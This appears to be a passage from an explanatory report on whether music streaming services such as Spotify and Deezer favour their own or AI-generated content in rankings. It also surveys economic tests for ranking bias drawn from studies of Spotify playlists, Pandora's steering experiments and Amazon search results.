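Then Spotify's staff put the tracks on playlists. A former employee told Pelly that from 2017 editors could see figures for each playlist on "music commissioned to fit a certain playlist/mood with improved margins". Senior staff pointed these tracks out to editors and encouraged them to add more. Some editors disliked this, and one former employee said objecting "was like trying to stop a train that was already leaving" (reprinted in Exclaim!, *Spotify is filling playlists with ghost artists, new report claims*). According to Pelly, Spotify then brought in editors who minded less.

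By 2023 Spotify's PFC team was monitoring several hundred playlists. More than 150 of them consisted almost entirely of PFC tracks, including Deep Focus, Cocktail Jazz, Bossa Nova Dinner and Deep Sleep. Deep Focus alone had more than 4.5 million subscribers, according to The Fader's *Spotify is populating its playlists with "ghost artists"* (2024). KQED's presenter gave a higher figure, saying that hundreds of playlists were over 90 percent PFC, but she had probably confused the playlists Spotify monitored with the smaller number that were almost entirely PFC.

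Pelly's reporting goes beyond the Swedish investigations because it connects price to placement. The phrase "improved margins", which explains the program in financial terms, came to her from inside the company. Most of her account still relies on former employees, many of them anonymous, who may have left with grievances. But she could compare what they told her with the internal messages, which she read as evidence that staff gave PFC suppliers priority.

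### What Spotify said about the program

TechRadar's *Spotify has been filling your recommendations with fake artists* reports that Spotify denied encouraging staff to add PFC tracks and denied that its editors were unhappy. Spotify described the tracking of PFC figures as ordinary data-gathering. *Background music is a short-term win for DSPs*, an analysis by the music-industry research firm MIDiA Research, includes a longer statement from Spotify. The company says that people want background music, that editors choose whatever "positively resonates with our users", and that rights holders license this music to it like any other. It says the terms vary but no agreement promises a place on a playlist. It adds that listening to these suppliers' music "has remained consistent, and low, over the past decade."

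Exclaim! attached the old "categorically untrue" quotation to the 2024 dispute, which makes Spotify's position look firmer than it was. By 2024 the company no longer denied that it had a category of suppliers with their own terms, and it did not deny paying some of them less. Everything Pelly described is also consistent with Spotify promising no placement, since managers can pressure editors to favor a cheap track without any contract requiring it.

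"Low" is harder to assess because Spotify gave no number. In 2025 it told NPR that this kind of content was "a very small portion of the music available" on the service, but the share of the catalogue is weak evidence of how much people listen to it. Röhr's 2,700 songs would be a tiny part of any large music library, but people had streamed them 15 billion times. "Consistent" also fits poorly with the 50 names from 2017, which gained more than four times as many streams in the following two years as they had collected before. It could still be true if Spotify meant a share of all listening, which was also growing, or if other suppliers lost as many streams as these names gained.

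### The white-noise document

The clearest view of Spotify's own financial calculations comes from podcasts. Some people upload hours of rain, static or breaking waves as podcast episodes. Spotify places advertisements in them, and the makers could earn around $18,000 a month. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported on an internal Spotify document about these shows, which listeners were playing for 3 million hours a day as of January 2023. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify could ban white noise podcasts to boost annual profit* explains that Spotify had accidentally helped to create the audience, because its software was promoting "talk" over music and counted recordings of rain as talk.

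According to the document, Spotify considered removing the shows from its talk feed, banning new uploads and directing listeners to similar programming that was "more economical for Spotify" (Bloomberg, quoted in Tsai, *White Noise Podcasts on Spotify*). The company expected this to increase its annual gross profit by €35 million ($38 million), or about 3.5 cents per hour of listening.

Spotify told reporters that the proposal "did not come to fruition" and that white-noise podcasts were still on the service, according to TechRadar's *Spotify white noise podcasters can make $18k a month*. A Bloomberg follow-up listed in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* reported that Spotify reduced its advertising support for white-noise podcasters a few weeks later. Some podcasters also complained that episodes had disappeared. One lost roughly 50,000 downloads a day for about three weeks, but nothing published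 links the disappearances to the proposal.

The document is good evidence that Spotify had calculated what it could gain by moving listeners from outsiders' audio to something cheaper, but weaker evidence of self-preferencing. Spotify didn't carry out the plan, and Popular Science's *Spotify considered axing white noise podcasts to save $38 million* notes that the document did not specify the "comparable programming". The replacement could have been PFC tracks or, equally, sleep music from ordinary labels, whose streams draw on a royalty pool that Spotify has to pay out anyway.

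### How close PFC comes to self-preferencing

The comparison is weakest on ownership. Anonymous sources claimed that Spotify held the copyright, but Spotify contradicted them. Svenska Dagbladet's report on Sandelin describes a direct commission by Spotify but leaves open who owned the recordings. The PFC tracks that Pelly described come from production companies, which license them to Spotify. PFC therefore doesn't qualify as house content if the definition requires the platform to own what it favors. It does qualify under the wider definition, which includes music licensed for less than the usual payout, if Pelly's sources are right about the rate. The wider definition seems better here, because a harpist who loses her place on a sleep playlist to a cheaper recording is no better off if a production company, rather than Spotify, holds the copyright.

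The size of the discount on the recordings is unknown. The 30 percent that people sometimes quote is the figure for Discovery Mode, which KEXP's *Spotify and The Costs of the Perfect Playlist* lists separately from the stock music. At the payout rate that Music Business Worldwide assumed in 2017, Röhr's 15 billion streams would have earned roughly $87 million at full price. A 10 percent discount would have saved Spotify about $9 million over the life of the catalogue, and a 50 percent discount about $43 million. Röhr's income doesn't narrow the range, because nobody outside knows how much his label kept.

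Reporters have shown that PFC tracks held many of the spots on certain playlists. Röhr alone had 41 of the 270 songs on Stress Relief, a playlist with more than 1.45 million followers. The music writer David Turner used analytics data to show that Brian Eno, Bibio and Jon Hopkins had disappeared from the playlist Ambient Chill while tracks from Epidemic Sound had appeared on it. Those musicians did lose their places, but editors change playlists all the time, and Turner examined only one. Measuring how much listening shifted would require knowing what the same people would have played without Epidemic's tracks, and only Spotify could estimate that with any confidence.

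Spotify's spokesperson in the Nordic countries argued in 2024 that displacement was limited because the music sits mainly in the service's Focus section, away from "traditional genres in popular music". That is a fair point about pop singers, but it doesn't address the effect on people who make ambient music, quiet jazz or lo-fi beats, who would expect to find their audience in the Focus section.

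Editor-compiled playlists have also lost influence. Pelly said in *The Perfect Playlist Problem*, on the podcast Phantom Power, that a former Spotify employee regarded 2016 to 2019 as the playlists' peak, and that personalized recommendations and short videos now do more to introduce people to music. The reporting on PFC is almost entirely about editors, so it doesn't establish whether Spotify's recommendation software also favors the cheaper tracks.

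It is also unsettled whether editors chose the tracks on merit. Spotify says they picked music that listeners responded to, and some of it was evidently good, since people were asking online in 2017 where to buy it or find the sheet music. If editors would have chosen the same tracks at the full royalty rate, Spotify benefited from the discount without showing favoritism. But Pelly's sources describe managers promoting a category of music defined partly by its margin. Their account is credible and Spotify has not rebutted it in detail, so it seems likely that Spotify did treat some cheaper music better than comparable music from outsiders. That is close to self-preferencing, and closer than Discovery Mode, which Spotify openly offers to artists and labels. Harpists could not have enrolled in PFC, and few of them would have known about it.

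No one has shown that any of this involved AI. The makers reporters identified were human, including Romdhane, Svedlund, Röhr and the jazz player in the recording session. A former playlist editor told Pelly that AI could probably do the same job now, and Pelly reported that Epidemic Sound was interested in using AI to enlarge its catalogue. Spotify says it neither promotes nor penalizes tracks made with AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Spotify denies it's pushing unwanted AI slop onto subscribers*. Under PFC, Spotify still had to license cheap background music from someone else. A service with its own AI generator could skip the production company and the session players, and would then own the recordings outright.

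## Which platforms promote their own AI content today?

No published evidence shows Deezer or Spotify generating its own music with AI and promoting it over musicians' work. Deezer does replace outsiders' noise recordings, such as rain or static, with its own, but nobody has shown that AI made the replacements. Spotify is preparing an AI tool that would let subscribers remix other people's songs, and may launch it in early 2027. Both companies keep tens of millions of outsiders' tracks, many AI-generated, out of their recommendations. Whether any of this favors a company's own AI content depends on who owns the tracks, whether AI made them, how the service ranks them, and who gets paid when they play.

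### Deezer's replacement noise

Universal Music Group and Deezer (2023) announced a payout reform that began the clearest case of a streaming service replacing outside recordings with its own content. Their "artist-centric" model gives extra weight to artists with at least 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 listeners, and to songs that people actively engage with. Deezer also planned to replace "non-artist noise", then about 2 percent of its streams, with its own content "in the functional music space" and to keep that content out of the royalty pool. Jeronimo Folgueira, Deezer's chief executive at the time, argued that the sound of rain or a washing machine was obviously worth less than a song by someone's favorite artist.

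Deezer then started deleting tracks, and by March 2024 it had removed more than 26 million, over 13 percent of its catalogue, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer has deleted 26m ‘useless’ tracks since it launched artist-centric model*. The total included noise as well as albums made of one track copied over and over. FUGA, a distributor that delivers labels' music to streaming services, now warns its clients that Deezer removes noise tracks uploaded by others, will probably block new ones, and is replacing them with "Deezer-owned or Deezer-controlled assets". Deezer's annual report (2026) describes the replacement as still under way.

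These tracks count as house content whether Deezer owns them or only controls them. The advantage they get depends little on ranking, because Deezer removes the competing tracks from the service altogether. A sound recordist who spent a month capturing rain in a forest has her tracks removed along with those of someone who uploaded ten thousand copies of the same static, although an unbiased ranking system could have distinguished between them.

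The payment terms make the swap look much less like a way to save money. Deezer took in about €500 million in subscription fees in 2025 and paid roughly 70 percent of that, or €350 million, to rights holders. If noise still accounted for 2 percent of streams and every stream earned the same, noise makers would have collected about €7 million. Deezer leaves its own noise out of the pool, so it saves none of that money. The €7 million should go to other rights holders, raising their rate per stream by about 2 percent, and Universal gains from that as a large rights holder. Folgueira told Music Business Worldwide that the aim was to declutter the service and increase the market share of artists whose music its users value.

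*Deezer's New Model Involves Deleting "Non-Artist" Content, But Where is the Line?*, a law-review commentary, criticizes the "non-artist" category as ambiguous and mentions gamma waves for studying as an example of what Deezer might delete. FUGA's definition covers recordings that aren't primarily musical, and Deezer's classification is final. FUGA therefore advises clients who release wellness or nature recordings to make the artist's identity and the musical structure clear. An ambient musician could improve her chances with Deezer by adding a few chords, even if they didn't improve the recording.

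Spotify dealt with the same kind of recording by paying less for it. Fortune (2023) reported that from 2024, noise tracks would have to last at least two minutes to earn royalties, in addition to a planned cut in their rate. Outsiders could still upload rain recordings to Spotify and earn something from them. They can also reach a far larger audience there, since Spotify had 293 million subscribers in May 2026 and Deezer had 9.1 million at the end of 2025. It is therefore hard to argue that Deezer alone can shut noise makers out of the market, though a recordist whose listeners were mostly on Deezer would have lost them.

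It is unknown whether AI made any of the replacement tracks. Deezer and Universal defined the tracks by ownership when they announced the plan, and Deezer defined them the same way when it described the model in its annual report. AI would add little here, because a few lines of ordinary code can produce white noise and a good recording of rain can loop all night. A generator would be more useful if Deezer moved from noise into quiet music, which the phrase "functional music" could easily include. It could then produce hundreds of tracks like "Rain on Glass" that would compete with the harpist.

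### Deezer and outsiders' AI music

Deezer restricts AI music from outsiders. Its software detects and labels fully AI-generated tracks and removes them from algorithmic recommendations, and its editors leave them off playlists, though listeners can still search for them. Wendel (2026) reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer had excluded more than 42 million such tracks since it introduced the detector, and that it planned to let users also hide AI music from their searches before the end of 2026.

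In January 2025, about 10 percent of the music delivered to Deezer was fully AI-generated. Deezer (2025) put the share at 28 percent that September, or more than 30,000 tracks a day. By April 2026 it had reached 44 percent, about 75,000 tracks a day, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026). Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that the share passed half in July. Deezer also announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for several months.

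Few people seem to listen to this music. In September 2025 it accounted for roughly 0.5 percent of streams on Deezer, which judged up to 70 percent of those streams fraudulent. At that rate, real listeners playing AI tracks produced about 1.5 of every 1,000 streams. For all of 2025, Deezer put the fraudulent share at up to 85 percent. It doesn't pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent.

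This policy does not directly favor Deezer's own content. When Deezer drops an AI track from a playlist, the slot normally goes to a musician or label that collects the usual royalty, so Deezer saves nothing. The policy could favor Deezer if it used AI to make its own noise tracks. Deezer's rule excludes AI-generated songs, and a recording of rain is hardly a song. Deezer could therefore promote its own AI-generated noise without breaking the rule, while outsiders could not offer competing noise of any kind. There is no sign that it has done so.

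### Spotify's rules for AI personas and slop

In September 2025, while announcing new rules on impersonation and spam, Spotify said that it "does not create or own music". If that is accurate, any house content it has must be licensed, as Perfect Fit Content is.

Spotify's best-known measure against AI music is the "AI Persona" badge, announced on August 11, 2026, for profiles whose public identity may be AI-generated and doesn't represent a real person. Artists can add the badge themselves. Spotify's staff also review profiles for "photorealistic AI-generated identities", starting with those above a certain audience size. If they decide that a profile fits, they label it "Likely AI Persona", according to The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles*, and the artist can appeal. The badges started to appear in mid-September. By default, Spotify leaves music from these profiles out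 of editorial playlists and personalized recommendations, except for listeners who follow the profile.

The badge concerns an artist's persona, not how the music was made. The rule covers a human guitarist who uses an AI-generated face, and Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) notes that some artists use AI only for their persona. It doesn't cover a real person who generates all her music with AI but appears under her own name, though she can choose to disclose her use of AI in the credits. The rule makes sense as a response to cases like the Velvet Sundown, an invented band that drew a large audience in 2025. Carman's *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI* (2026) reports that the band's creators distributed AI-generated photos of its imaginary members.

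Spotify also filters individual tracks. Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, reports that the company identified the 50 million tracks it now withholds from recommendations partly by looking at what listeners skipped, ignored or complained about. It also used upload patterns, metadata and other companies' AI detectors. Using those detectors may conflict with Spotify's 2025 assurance that it treats all music equally, whatever tools the maker used. There is no conflict if a detector only helps to confirm that an account is flooding the service, but there is if a positive result can get a track withheld even though listeners like it. Houghton writes that Spotify excludes fully synthetic tracks from editorial playlists, which goes further than Spotify's own description of its rules for personas and spam.

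In October 2026, the press reported 75 million deleted tracks as part of Spotify's one-year progress update, but Spotify had already given the same number in September 2025 for the previous twelve months. Either Spotify removed about as many tracks in each of the two years, or the newer reports repeat the old total. The number covers spam in general, including duplicates and artificially short tracks, so it doesn't measure how much AI music Spotify has deleted.

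These measures demote outsiders' AI music, but it is less clear whether they would stop Spotify from promoting AI tracks of its own. If Spotify released a sleep track called "Rain on Glass" under an invented name, with a photograph of a wet window on the profile, a reviewer would find no photorealistic person, and few listeners would skip a track they play to fall asleep. The track might pass both tests, which Spotify itself would apply. Ghost artists with human-made music could probably pass the persona test too, if their profiles also showed no photorealistic person.

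### The licensed remix tool

Spotify's planned remix tool is the closest the company has come to AI content of its own. On May 21, 2026, Spotify and Universal announced licenses for the tool, which will work only with songs by artists who agree to take part. A subscriber who pays for the tool might turn a folk song into a dance track, or make it sound as if another artist were singing it. All Spotify users would be able to play these covers and remixes, according to Music Business Worldwide.

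Merlin, the publisher Kobalt and the distributor Believe signed similar deals between August and October. As of late October, Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner, but its co-chief executive Gustav Söderström had said it could go ahead without every major label. The *Financial Times* reported that Spotify planned to launch in the first quarter of 2027 and might announce it around the Grammy Awards on February 7, though the newspaper's sources said neither the date nor the price was final.

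Artists decide for themselves whether to take part, even when their label has signed a deal. One person told the *Financial Times* that today's stars had been harder to persuade than some veterans. But Universal's digital chief, Michael Nash, told investors that the company had discussed the product with thousands of artists and that a considerable proportion had agreed.

AI will make these recordings, but the companies announced who would share the income without saying who would own the remixes. Under the plan the *Financial Times* described, the original song's artists receive the royalties, and plays of the remix count toward the original on Spotify's charts. Söderström told investors in September that a fan's remix increases the artist's share of the streaming pool. If he meant that remixes earn the usual royalty rate, they aren't house content.

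송 (2026), in *스포티파이 AI 리믹스, 유니버설 계약은 끝났지만 주요 스타 설득이 원로보다 어렵다*, a summary of press reports on a Korean news site, describes the revenue split for Spotify's AI remixes as unsettled. In separate conversations about Universal's AI deals, people had proposed either ordinary streaming royalties, of which artists usually get the smaller part, or an even split. It was also unclear whether Spotify would take its usual 30 to 35 percent or ask for more to cover the cost of running the AI. If it kept 40 percent of remix revenue instead of 30, it would pay out €600 rather than €700 on every €1,000, and remixes would then count as house AI content.

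Even at the usual rate, Spotify would have a reason to promote remixes, because they advertise the tool. An analyst at Bernstein estimated that 7 to 8 percent of Spotify's US subscribers might buy it by the end of 2028. If 7 percent of the imaginary service's 10 million subscribers paid €5 a month for it, they would bring in €3.5 million a month. If the service kept 30 percent, it would earn about €1 million. That is a fairly weak incentive next to the €7 million the same service could save by moving a tenth of its listening to house tracks that count in the pool.

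Musicians outside the program could lose more than Spotify gains. If remixes took 5 percent of listening on the imaginary service, about €3.5 million a month would move from other rights holders to the artists whose songs were remixed. Söderström presented the tool as a source of income for artists from the 1980s and 1990s, whose best hope had been a cover by another artist. A harpist could opt in if her distributor has a deal, but few people will pay to remix a song they've never heard.

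### Restricting AI music while selling an AI tool

Some musicians find Spotify's two policies hypocritical. In *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion*, Kołodziej (2026) argued that Spotify fights fake listeners because they divert money from honest artists, but is now inviting users to mass-produce synthetic versions of existing songs. He accepts that the listeners to these versions may be real, but objects that the recordings are artificial and will probably favor songs that were already successful. He had expected AI to arrive on streaming services disguised as human bands, and now "the platform itself wants to build it."

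Permission explains only some of Spotify's restrictions. An outsider who clones a singer's voice without asking harms her in a way that a licensed remix doesn't, and since 2025 Spotify has allowed vocal imitation only when the imitated artist has authorized it. But the slop filter can also catch an outsider's original AI-generated track that imitates nobody, because listeners skip it or because it arrives with a thousand others. Fan remixes could easily have the same faults, since thousands of versions of one song would look a lot like the duplicates and mass uploads that the filter targets.

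A fair comparison would need two AI-generated dance versions of the same folk song, both made with the artist's permission. One would come from Spotify's tool, and a label would make the other with a rival generator such as Suno and deliver it in the ordinary way. If listeners responded similarly to both but Spotify recommended only its own tool's version, that would be self-preferencing. Even if outsiders owned both recordings, Spotify would be favoring its own software over a competitor's. Nobody can make this comparison until the tool is public. Spotify does let people upload and earn money from tracks made with other companies' generators, as Tubefilter (2026) reported in August.

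The musicians' deeper fear is that Spotify will push AI music it owns. Stereogum links that fear to the ghost-artist dispute and suggests that the persona policy will prevent this, at least in theory. The policy seems unlikely to affect remixes, since they are versions of songs by real artists. Spotify is building a way to include remixes in playlists. If only users can add them, and only to their own playlists, Spotify gains no new power over what people hear. If Spotify's editors and software can add them too, the company will have to decide how often a remix takes a new song's place. Kołodziej is right about the incentive, but there is no conduct to judge yet.

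### Services that stop paying for AI tracks

Other music services have their own rules. Houghton says Apple Music and Amazon Music rely mostly on distributors, who must tag AI content and prove consent for the training data. Tidal uses detection software and pays nothing for fully AI-generated tracks, though it lets them stay on the service.

Tidal's rule protects human musicians only if they receive the money withheld from AI tracks. If unpaid AI tracks made up 1 percent of streams on the imaginary service and the service kept their share of the pool, it would save €700,000 a month and have a reason to recommend them. Neither Houghton nor Paul reports who receives the money at Tidal or describes Tidal promoting such tracks. The risk arises when a service refuses to pay for AI music but keeps recommending it. Deezer avoids this by also removing AI music from its recommendations.

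### The four facts, case by case

These cases all come from music streaming. Tubefilter notes that some platforms outside music streaming already had tools for generating public content when Spotify did not. As with Spotify's remixes, whether that content is house content depends on the contracts. Contracts differ between businesses, so Deezer's and Spotify's practices are a poor guide to those of video apps, Chinese music services, audiobook stores or stock-image libraries.

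None of the music cases clearly has all four facts that a self-preferencing complaint would need, and the closest one may not involve AI.

| Case | AI-made? | Platform's own? | Ranked above its merits? | Displaces comparable work? | Enough power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's replacement noise | Unknown | Yes | Yes, since Deezer removes outsiders' noise | Yes | Doubtful, with 9.1 million subscribers |
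| Outsiders' AI music on Deezer | Yes | No | No, Deezer doesn't recommend it | Little, at about 0.5 percent of streams | Doubtful |
| AI personas and slop on Spotify | Often | No | No, Spotify doesn't recommend them by default | Some, through listeners' own searches | Possibly, with 293 million subscribers |
| Remixes made with Spotify's tool | Yes | Depends on ownership and Spotify's cut | Not launched | Not launched | Possibly |
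| Unpaid AI tracks on Tidal | Yes | No, but they may cost Tidal nothing | No evidence | Unknown | Unknown |

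## How can anyone tell whether a ranking is biased?

Bias is easy to identify with Deezer's noise tracks because Deezer removes the competing recordings. Usually the outside tracks stay on the service, and an observer sees only that one of the platform's own tracks is near the top of a playlist. That position alone doesn't prove bias, since listeners may like the track.

Stream counts don't show whether a ranking is biased either, because a high position produces streams. After six months at the top of Sleep, "Rain on Glass" might have ten million plays, and the service could cite them as evidence that the track belongs there. But the harpist's "Lullaby in D" might have received most of those plays if it had held the same position.

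### How much a playlist adds

Spotify's editors tend to pick songs that are already rising, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate a playlist's effect. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, avoided this by looking only at the few days around each change, since a song's underlying popularity rarely jumps overnight. On October 5, 2017, editors added Kane Brown's "What Ifs" to Today's Top Hits, Spotify's most popular playlist, with 18.5 million followers. The song's daily US streams rose by about 100,000, then fell by about as much when the editors dropped it four weeks later.

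On average, a song stayed on Today's Top Hits for 74 days, which added 19.4 million streams, almost a quarter of all the streams such songs received. The added streams were worth about $77,000 in royalties.

New songs have no earlier streams to compare with, so Aguiar and Waldfogel used New Music Friday, a weekly list of 50 new releases that Spotify's editors compile separately for each country. Songs ranked first were over 80 percentage points more likely than songs ranked fiftieth to reach that country's 200 most-streamed songs. When they compared the same song in countries where editors had ranked it differently, the gap shrank to just under 50 points. Position therefore accounted for a little over half of the advantage, and the editors' skill in spotting hits for the rest. The benefit was still visible 100 days later, although songs leave the list after a week.

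### The matching test and the outcome test

Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) call a ranking biased if no way of weighing consumers' benefits against sellers' would justify it. Nobody can observe those benefits directly, so in practice economists use one of two tests.

The matching test compares house items with outside items that have the same visible features. For sleep music, these might be length, tempo, loudness, release date and the artist's earlier streams. If house tracks rank higher than matching outside tracks, that indicates bias. Economists call this kind of comparison "conditioning on observables".

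The outcome test compares how well a platform's own items and outside items do with the audience when they are ranked in the same position. If a music service puts both kinds of track in fifth place because it expects them to be equally popular, they should turn out about equally popular on average. If its own tracks consistently do worse in fifth place, the service must have held them to a lower standard.

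Suppose the imaginary streaming service rotates a few hundred tracks through its quiet playlists and counts how many listeners save each one to their library. Saves are a better measure for sleep music than completed plays, because a track can play to the end after the listener has fallen asleep.

| Position | Saves per 1,000 listeners, outside tracks | Saves per 1,000 listeners, house tracks |
|---|---|---|
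| 1st | 45 | 30 |
| 5th | 30 | 20 |
| 9th | 20 | 13 |

House tracks in first place do only as well as outside tracks in fifth, and house tracks in fifth do as well as outside tracks in ninth, so the service is boosting its own tracks by about four places. It ranks them as if one save on a house track were worth one and a half saves on an outside track. If the two columns were equal, there would be no sign of bias, even if house tracks held all top ten places.

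Both tests can mislead. The matching test accounts only for the features the researcher measures. If the service's engineers keep the volume steady so that nothing wakes the listener, and the researcher doesn't measure this, the researcher will mistake a real advantage for favoritism. The test can also miss earlier favoritism. Suppose the service promoted "Rain on Glass" heavily last year, and the researcher now compares it with outside tracks that have as many past streams. Its position will look normal for a track that popular, because the matching includes the streams it gained from the promotion.

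The outcome test doesn't require a list of features, but it depends on a track's position reflecting the service's own judgment. On a playlist that most people shuffle, the order may mean very little. A researcher can then only compare the tracks that made the list, and comparing their averages can mislead. Suppose the service admits any track it expects to get at least 15 saves per 1,000 listeners. The house tracks all get between 15 and 25, while the outside tracks include a few old favorites that get 100. The outside average will be higher even though every track had to meet the same threshold. A fair comparison would be between the weakest tracks the service admitted from each group.

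Promotion elsewhere can also distort the outcome test. If the service also plays its own tracks on autoplay, they will gather extra saves and look as good as the outside tracks beside them. If a record label advertises its song on television, the song will outperform its neighbors on the playlist, and the service will appear to have favored those neighbors.

### What the tests found on Spotify

In *Playlisting Favorites*, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021) ran both tests on the top 20 places of New Music Friday to see whether Spotify's editors favored men over women, or favored the three major labels (Universal, Sony and Warner), which had all owned shares in Spotify. Their data covered 5,736 songs in 26 countries between April and December 2017.

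New Music Friday suits the outcome test because each song keeps the same position for its whole week on the list. At the same rank, songs from independent labels were streamed less than songs from major labels, so the editors had apparently favored the independents by about two places. Songs by women got a boost of about 1.4 places, mainly outside the top ten.

The matching test gave the opposite result for labels. Independent songs ranked about one place worse than major-label songs after accounting for the artist's streams in the previous year, the song's tempo and key, and scores for qualities such as "danceability". On its own, this test would have suggested that Spotify favored the majors. The economists trust the outcome test more because major-label songs may have commercial advantages that the matching test doesn't account for.

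They also estimated how much the editors seemed to value independent songs relative to major-label ones. Suppose a major-label song ranked first earns 100,000 streams, an independent song ranked second earns 50,000, and a major-label song ranked third earns 60,000. Ranking the independent song above the third song implies that the editors count an independent stream as worth at least 60/50, or 1.2, major-label streams. Ranking it below the first song implies a value of at most 100/50, or 2. Applying such limits across all 20 ranks gave a value of 1.40 to 1.45.

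The result held when the economists counted only first-week streams and when they accounted for the other playlists that carried each song. But they couldn't observe all the promotion outside Spotify, so a television campaign or radio play could still explain part of the gap.

Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen later followed 519,810 new songs on the 3,267 most-followed new-music playlists between 2017 and 2020 (*Platform Power Struggle*, 2024). The independents' share of playlist slots, weighted by followers, rose from 38 to 55 percent. They again found that Spotify's playlists favored independent songs, at least compared with playlists that the major labels run on the service. The labels have a reason to favor their own songs, so this comparison can't show whether Spotify's playlists or the labels' were closer to neutral.

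Spotify may have promoted independent songs to save money, because people in the industry generally believe that independent music is cheaper for it to license. But playlists run by neither Spotify nor a major label also promoted independent songs more aggressively than the labels' playlists did, and their curators saved no royalties by doing so. It is also uncertain whether independent music is cheaper. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms*, which set US online radio royalties for 2016 to 2020, records Pandora's argument that on-demand services paid Merlin's independent labels about as much as they paid the majors. Spotify's editors may have liked the music, or wanted to answer critics who said they neglected independent artists.

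Neither Spotify study can distinguish house content from other independent music. The 2021 study classified a label as major if its name contained one of about 40 known names, such as Columbia or Atlantic, and counted every other label as independent. Any ghost-artist tracks on the list would therefore have been in the same group as tracks from a harpist's small label.

### The Pandora experiments

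Researchers can study Spotify's playlists only from outside, by working backward from what its editors did. Pandora changed its own rankings in experiments it presented to the Copyright Royalty Board in the Web IV proceeding. The economist Carl Shapiro explained the design in *Steering Experiments*. For 13 weeks from June 2014, Pandora randomly assigned listeners to twelve test groups and a control group. Each test group heard one major label's recordings 15 or 30 percent more or less often than usual. A label with 20 percent of all plays would rise to 23 percent under the 15 percent increase and to 26 percent under the 30 percent increase.

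None of the six changes of 15 percent had a statistically detectable effect on how long people listened. Among the 30 percent changes, only playing more Sony and playing less Universal did. The exact sizes of the effects are blacked out in Pandora's public filing, but Shapiro calculated that even the larger changes would be profitable if the favored label gave Pandora the same discount Merlin had.

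The method was crude because Pandora raised or lowered the odds of playing a label's songs by the same factor for every listener and station. In *Written Direct Testimony of Stephan McBride*, the Pandora scientist said a more targeted approach would almost certainly have disturbed listeners even less. For instance, Pandora could play fewer of Sony's minor album tracks without changing how often it played the hit singles. He also said the company had run similar tests for business reasons in 2013 and early 2014, before anyone needed them as evidence.

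Pandora's results weaken a defense that a service accused of bias may offer, that its audience would have left if the rankings were bad. Pandora's listeners barely reacted when it deliberately changed the mix. But the experiments lasted a single summer and only swapped professionally made songs for one another. Listening fell gradually in the groups that heard 30 percent more of one label, though the decline slowed with time. Replacing songs with generated music might put listeners off much faster.

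SoundExchange, which collects digital royalties for labels and performers, objected that Pandora hadn't told listeners it was steering them toward certain labels' music, and that a rival might drive them away by advertising this. Pandora had also missed its targets for many labels under its actual deal with Merlin, and it played some of them less than before. The judges still accepted that Pandora could steer listeners, and they considered this a healthy source of price competition between labels.

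### What the tests found on Amazon

In online shopping, most of the evidence comes from the matching test. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) had a panel of shoppers install a browser extension that recorded their Amazon search results. Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, ranked higher than products with similar visible features. The extra prominence was 30 to 60 percent of what sponsored products get.

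Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, analyzed more than 8 million search results from 22 of Amazon's national sites. Amazon's products ranked 24 positions better on average than others with the same basic characteristics. Because shoppers may trust Amazon's name, which those characteristics don't capture, Waldfogel made the same calculation for 142 other popular brands. Amazon's advantage was large by comparison.

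His most telling evidence is that Amazon's advantage fell from about 30 positions to about 20 shortly after September 2023, when the European Commission named Amazon a gatekeeper and made it subject to a ban on self-preferencing. The other brands stayed where they were, and Amazon's advantage also fell outside Europe. Shoppers' tastes are unlikely to have changed so suddenly for one company's products. The fall suggests that at least part of the advantage had been Amazon's choice, although it could also mean that Amazon pushed down products people liked in order to please regulators.

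Another possible explanation is that Amazon withdrew its best-placed products, which would lower the average advantage of the rest without any change in how the software ranked them. According to MLex's *Amazon dialed down self-preferencing amid EU, US scrutiny, economist says*, Amazon products began to disappear from search results in 2023.

Not all researchers find favoritism. One team measured how visible each offer was across an entire marketplace, instead of its position in particular searches, and found almost no self-preferencing in three of Amazon's international marketplaces. The choice of measure may determine whether a study finds favoritism, because an item can rank first for "batteries" and still be hard to find for shoppers who type something else.

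### What changes with AI content

The Spotify data end in 2020, and Amazon's goods are mostly physical products with a brand and a price. AI-generated music lacks much of the information that both tests rely on.

A service could generate 10,000 slightly different recordings of piano and rain. Matching should become easier in one respect, since near-copies leave little room for hidden differences in quality. But each track would have a small audience. If 500 people heard a track and each had a 2 percent chance of saving it, an auditor would expect ten saves, but chance alone could easily make that seven or thirteen. The auditor would learn almost nothing about any single track and would have to add up the results for each owner.

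Adding up the places a service gives its own tracks also reveals favoritism that a comparison of ranks would miss. Suppose 30 of the 100 tracks on a Sleep playlist belong to the service, and each ranks exactly where its number of saves would put it. The service might still have favored itself earlier, when its software chose which recordings to consider. Neither test would account for a harpist whose track never reached the list.

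Researchers also lose reputation as a predictor. Aguiar and colleagues could use an artist's earlier streams to predict how a new song would do, but an invented artist has none, and a service could switch to a new name whenever the old one did badly.

AI detectors make mistakes, and random ones tend to hide bias. In the Sleep playlist example, house tracks in fifth place earn 20 saves and outside tracks 30. If an auditor had equal numbers of each and mislabeled a quarter of both groups, the averages would become 22.5 and 27.5, which would halve the gap. Systematic mistakes, such as flagging the dullest human recordings as AI, could also create the appearance of bias. Even a perfect detector would show only how a track was made, so it would lump the service's tracks together with AI music that outsiders uploaded.

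Finding out who owns a track is harder. Swedish reporters searched a register of songwriters to trace Spotify's ghost artists. A service that generates a track and owes nobody for it has no need to register a songwriter, so that record might not exist.

### What an auditor would need

The service itself holds nearly all of the missing information.

| Record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
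| Owner, license terms and royalty rate of every track | Which tracks are house content |
| Production records for house tracks | Which of them are AI-generated, without relying on a detector |
| Every placement, with its date, position and audience | How much exposure each track received |
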